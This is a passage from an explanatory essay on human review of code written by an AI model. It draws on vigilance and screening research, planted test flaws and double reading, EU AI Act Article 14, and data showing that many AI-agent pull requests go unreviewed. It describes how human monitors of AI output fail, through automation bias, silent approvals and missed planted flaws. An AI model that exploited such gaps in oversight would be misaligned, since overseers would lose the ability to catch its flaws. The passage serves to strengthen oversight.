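Because real weapons are rare, airports use software to insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tell the screener it was a test. Further experiments that Wolfe's group published in 2007 support this approach. Short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people miss fewer targets later, when targets were rare and feedback had stopped. Several other remedies failed. Rarity had mainly made people less willing to report a target, without making them worse at telling targets from clutter, so a firm that uses test cases should expect more false alarms as well as fewer misses.

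The example firm gives each reviewer two test cases a week, which look like ordinary held changes. These 12 extra cases a week raise the average wait from 35 minutes to about an hour. If the team catches half of the 156 test cases it gets in a quarter, its true catch rate is probably between 42% and 58%. One reviewer's 26 tests would give a margin of about 19 points either way, which is too wide for ranking reviewers. The merging software has to recognise each test case by its hash and refuse it, or the firm will eventually merge one of the test flaws into its own product.

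In European breast screening, two specialists often read each X-ray separately. Taylor and Potts found in a 2008 review that two readers, with another expert to settle disagreements, detected somewhat under 10% more cancers than one reader and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests.

A second code reviewer adds less if both reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose half of the planted flaws are as easy to find as the SQL injection (65%) and half are as hard as the missing check (21%). One reviewer would find 43% of them. If the second reviewer's misses were unrelated to the first's, the pair would find 68%. But both struggle with the hard half, so together they would find 88% of the easy flaws and 38% of the hard ones, or 63% overall. For a change with a 0.1% score and a possible loss of $2 million, the extra 20 points are worth about $400, and a second reading costs $100. With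 a possible loss of $250,000, they are worth only about $50. The firm therefore reserves second readings for high-loss cases. The second reviewer doesn't see the first one's verdict.

The evidence for rotation is mixed. In the 1940s, Mackworth had people watch a pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them within half an hour. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues varied the order in which second readers saw the X-rays of nearly 1.2 million women in England, so that the two readers would tire on different cases, but detection did not improve (0.88% against 0.87%). Interruptions may be a bigger problem than tiredness. In *Less is More*, longer interruptions were associated with a lower chance of finding the exposed information. The firm gives reviewers half-days without meetings, then moves them to other work. Every quarter, it also changes which team's code they review, mainly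 so that nobody gets used to one team's habits or becomes reluctant to reject a friend's work.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will require human oversight of some AI systems once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect. Under Article 14, providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

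- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anybody acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

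The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if it serves a listed purpose in fields such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, policing and the courts. Neither writing code nor running a shop's checkout is a listed purpose, so Article 14 doesn't require the example firm to review B's changes. If the firm sold software that ranks job applicants, the article would apply to that product but would concern the recruiters who use it, not the people who checked its code.

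The list still fairly describes what a reviewer needs. The item on automation bias may be the hardest to meet. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experimental research in 2010 and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

### Whether human review becomes a formality

Critics of human oversight say it mostly provides somebody to blame. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people cannot do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems. Many programmers have come to a similar view about code. One article collected in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) is called "AI Wrote the Code. Now Nobody Can Review It". These are opinions, but the doubling of silent approvals at the company studied by He and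 colleagues is consistent with them.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular public projects on GitHub. About 61% had no review, and a person took part in reviewing 16%. Some of that participation was slight. Of the comments people wrote, 28% were commands to an AI agent, and the paper's "human review" category includes remarks such as "thanks".

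In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing similar shares of each (30% and 31%), but they took part differently. People alone reviewed 6% of the AI-written pull requests and 17% of the human-written ones. Commands to an agent made up 26% of human comments on AI-written work, but under 2% on human-written work. Review was patchy before agents arrived, so some of the neglect that critics blame on AI predates it.

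The case for keeping human reviewers is that they can notice problems no check was designed to find, and that their mistakes have different causes from B's. The experiments also show that how many flaws reviewers catch depends heavily on their instructions. Suppose a change from B has a 0.1% score and a possible loss of $2 million, and holding it for review costs $300. If the reviewer catches 12% of flaws, as the uninstructed participants in *Less is More* did, the hold saves $240 on average. That is less than it costs, and the firm would do better to have model A rewrite the change. If the reviewer catches 54%, as the instructed participants did, the hold saves $1,080.

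An assessor who wants to know which kind of review a firm has should ignore the share of changes with a human approval, because silent approvals can keep that figure high. More useful measures are:

- the share of planted test cases that reviewers catch, by type of flaw, with the number of tests
- the share of harmless changes that they reject
- how often they overrule an automated recommendation, including some that the assessor has deliberately made wrong
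- the time they have a change open, compared with its length
- the share of cases that pass by default, and the age of the oldest case in the queue

The top tier handles too few cases to evaluate statistically, so the assessor has to test it directly. CoSAI recommends quarterly discussion exercises, as well as full-team simulations that check whether escalation works. In the example firm, the assessor calls the duty engineer at three in the morning, reports a confirmed planted flaw in a model set up for the test, and says that the incident commander isn't answering. The assessor then measures how many minutes pass before the gateway refuses a request to that model.
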